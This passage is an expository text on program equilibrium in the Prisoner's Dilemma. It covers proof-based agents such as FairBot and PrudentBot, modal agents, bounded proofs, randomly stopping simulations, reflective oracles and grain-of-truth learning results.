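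4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both FairBots cooperate and earn 3, because each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates. A different agent might cooperate unless it can prove that its opponent defects. By the same argument, PA proves that two of these agents defect against each other.

A FairBot could not gain by printing D after the other has found its proof, because a program that did this would have a different text, and PA would not prove that it cooperates. Two FairBots don't need the same text to cooperate, or even the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" still cooperates with one using PA plus "PA is inconsistent".

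FairBot earns 3 against ALWAYS_C, but could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do better. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA plus "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against ALWAYS_D. PrudentBot defects against ALWAYS_C, which fails the second test, but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The second test needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against ALWAYS_D only because it finds no proof that ALWAYS_D cooperates. To show that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything.

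### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what PA, possibly with added assumptions about consistency, can prove about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. One can write each modal agent as a formula in Gödel-Löb provability logic, which has rules for □ but no numbers or programs.

A finite calculation in this logic gives the result of any match between two modal agents. It works out both agents' moves at level 0, then level 1, and so on. At each level, □P counts as true if P is true at every lower level. There are no levels below 0, so every □P is true there. After some level the moves stop changing, and those are the moves the agents actually make.

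| Whose move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against ALWAYS_D | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against ALWAYS_C | C | C | D | D |

In the second row, "ALWAYS_D cooperates" is false at level 0, so from level 1 on it no longer counts as provable and FairBot defects. In the last row, PrudentBot needs a proof of "if PA is consistent, then ALWAYS_C defects against ALWAYS_D". At level 0 everything counts as provable, even a contradiction, so "PA is consistent" is false and the conditional is true. At level 1 PA counts as consistent and the conditional is false, so PrudentBot defects from level 2 on. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program to do these calculations and used it to check their results.

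These matches are decidable, even though no algorithm can decide what PA proves in general, because modal agents can inspect each other only in limited ways. They can't compare texts, and their moves can't depend on a hidden program, as Sleeper's do. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that PA can prove equivalent. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it treats a reformatted copy of itself differently from an exact one. The restriction on inspection differs from those that make other classes predictable, which limit memory or running time.

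Even within this class, no agent does best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with ALWAYS_D. ALWAYS_C earns 3 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 1. More generally, if two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

### Proofs of limited length

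FairBot always halts if it searches only proofs of up to k characters. Two such FairBots still cooperate when k is large enough. This isn't obvious, because one might expect both to reach the limit without finding a proof. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom gave the right answer with a valid argument.

Critch's proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a PA proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, if f grows fast enough, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

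How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when PA has to show that the proof exists. Let E(n) be a bound on the number of characters PA needs to prove that a given n-character proof exists. Then f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log k digits. Once PA has a general proof about all values of k, a proof about one particular value only needs to add a few lines containing that number.

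For two FairBots with the same limit, p(k) is "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k", and f(k) is k. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems, so the condition is easy to meet. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, its binary form has only 333 digits. But searching through proofs one by one would be hopeless even for modest limits, because even with an alphabet of two symbols there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ texts of up to 1,000 characters.

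Two different programs can also cooperate if each searches through longer proofs when its opponent's text is longer. A proof about an opponent has to mention that opponent, so the extra proof length allowed must grow somewhat faster than in proportion to the length of the opponent's text. Critch showed that any two agents that follow this rule, and cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, will cooperate once both their proof-length limits are large enough.

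The limit on proof length can stop the bounded FairBot from predicting that an opponent will cooperate. Suppose a contrarian opponent runs FairBot to the end and then does the opposite. FairBot can't find a proof that this opponent cooperates. If it did, it would cooperate, the opponent would defect, and PA would have proved something false. FairBot therefore defects, the contrarian cooperates, and FairBot earns 5. PA can prove that the contrarian cooperates by tracing the whole run, but every such proof is longer than FairBot's limit.

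The bounded FairBot also defects when it finds no proof within its limit that its opponent will cooperate, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about.

### Simulations that stop at random

An agent that runs its opponent doesn't need to understand it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removed the regress from simulation by adding a small chance of cooperating immediately:

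```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, own_text())
```

Grounded is Mirror with one extra test, which succeeds 5% of the time. When Grounded plays a copy of itself, each simulation has a 95% chance of starting another. One player needs 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations on average. The chance of needing at least 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that the simulations never end is zero. The innermost player cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with each simulation taking the place of an earlier round.

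Only one of the players needs the random test. When Grounded plays Mirror, it runs a Mirror that runs a Grounded, and so on, until one of the Grounded programs stops the chain. The two therefore cooperate, although Mirror can't finish a game against its own copy.

The random test gives defectors a small advantage. ALWAYS_D earns 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, while Grounded averages 0.95. If the chance of stopping is too high, defecting some of the time earns more than cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4, for which two copies of Grounded are in equilibrium if the chance of stopping is at most 2/3. With a temptation payoff of 5, the same calculation gives a maximum of 1/3.

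With three players, the simulations can multiply. If each program has a 5% chance of stopping at once and otherwise simulates both of the others, it starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and the whole process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending. A program could instead simulate one of the others at random, but if it sees a defection, it may be unable to tell which player to punish, because the simulated player might have defected only to punish the third.

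Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the players the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below 0.05 and treats the count as its round in an imaginary repeated game. In round 0, it moves immediately. In later rounds, it simulates every player with the start of the list removed. This puts the simulated players in earlier rounds, so the simulations must end. With a shared list, programs like these can reach any payoffs the players can achieve together, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing texts can.

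These programs need to detect players that use private random numbers. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a program's move depends on such numbers, so these programs check only whether a player reads them.

### Reflective oracles

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a favourable case because two players who copy each other have consistent outcomes to settle on. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. No pair of definite moves lets both players predict correctly and play their best replies. For example, if the second player predicts heads, it plays tails. If the first correctly predicts that, it also plays tails, so the second's prediction was wrong.

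Fallenstein and colleagues resolved this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query consists of a machine M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle, but it must halt with probability 1. An oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
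- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A contrarian M can query the oracle about whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", M would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering "no" would also be wrong, because M would always return 1. But if the oracle answers each way half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, in which case the third rule permits random answers. The oracle is then right about M's odds, and M can't exploit the randomness because it can't predict the individual answers. If M's query used 0.7 instead, the oracle would answer "yes" 30% of the time, and M would return 1 with probability 0.7.

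Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that follows these rules for all such machines at once. They then built agents that use it to choose whichever of two actions has the higher expected payoff. In Matching Pennies, let q be the probability that the second player chooses heads. The first player wins with probability q by choosing heads and 1 − q by choosing tails. To decide, it asks the oracle whether a machine that returns 1 with probability q does so with probability above 0.5. It chooses heads if q is above 0.5 and tails if q is below 0.5, and may randomise only if q is exactly 0.5. The second player decides the same way, with heads and tails swapped. The only consistent outcome is that both choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

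In any game, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they both defect and earn 1. Other agents can use the same oracle to cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise matches the other's probability of cooperating. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, then p = 0.05 + 0.95q and q = 0.05 + 0.95p, and the only solution is p = q = 1.

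The players must share one oracle. In the Battle of the Sexes, one reflective oracle leads both players to choose a and another leads both to choose b, so players with different oracles might choose different actions.

No program can compute, even approximately, the probabilities with which a reflective oracle answers. If one could, an ordinary program could estimate the chance that the oracle answers "yes" to the question "does this program return 1 with probability greater than 0.5?" It could then return 0 if its estimate was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Since the program makes no random choices, the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

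Some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that approach the right values, although nobody can tell in general how close the latest estimate is. Halting is also limit-computable, because a program can start with the answer "never halts" and change it if the program being tested halts. For a fixed, finite set of machines that ask a limited number of questions only about one another, Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to find suitable answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game.

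### Learning to predict other learners

So far, the players have known each other's code. In a repeated game, they might instead start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them as they play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict one another, and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Beliefs meet this condition if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

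This is hard to guarantee when all the players are choosing best replies to their own beliefs. It requires a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates either forever or until some round t, and then always defects. If anyone defects sooner, it defects from then on. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best reply of the same form. The class of all programs would be far more useful, but it may not contain the best reply to even a single program, as shown by Examiner, the opponent that sets an endless exam.

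In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proposed using the class of all strategies that machines with a shared reflective oracle can play. This class includes every computable strategy. It also includes a best reply to beliefs about the class, because that reply can use the oracle too. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper was the first to solve the grain-of-truth problem, but its statement and proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version were not entirely correct. Their 2025 paper gives a correct solution, proving that players with suitable beliefs about this class come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game.

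Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who don't know which game they are playing. Each player uses Thompson sampling, picking one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, playing the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picking again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply approaches 1. The strategies are limit-computable, so the theorem doesn't provide a program that plays them exactly.

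*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. It obtains a grain of truth for these agents using either reflective oracles or a variant called a reflective universal inductor.

### What each method needs from its opponent

The table compares four agents in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The last one uses a reflective oracle to maximise its expected payoff.

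| Agent | What it needs | Earns against a copy | Earns against ALWAYS_C | Earns against ALWAYS_D | A difficult opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | An opponent with the same text | 3 | 5 | 1 | A copy with an extra space |
| Bounded FairBot | A short enough proof that the opponent cooperates | 3 | 3 | 1 | A cooperator too complicated to prove anything about |
| Grounded, 5% chance of stopping | An opponent that halts when simulated | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | A program that runs forever when it reads Grounded's text |
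| Payoff maximiser with a reflective oracle | A shared oracle that no program can compute | 1 | 5 | 1 | A player with a different oracle |

Players can sometimes cooperate even if they use different methods. Oesterheld proved that FairBot, which searches for proofs, and Grounded, which runs simulations, cooperate with each other. If PA proves that Grounded cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does Grounded, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. PA can therefore prove that if it proves that Grounded cooperates, then Grounded cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that Grounded cooperates, so both players cooperate.

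PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with Grounded. The original requires a proof that its opponent defects against ALWAYS_D, but Grounded cooperates with ALWAYS_D 5% of the time. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects with at least a certain probability. The two programs cooperate if the required probability is 95% or lower. Above 95%, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.2, while Grounded averages 0.95. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of these agents.
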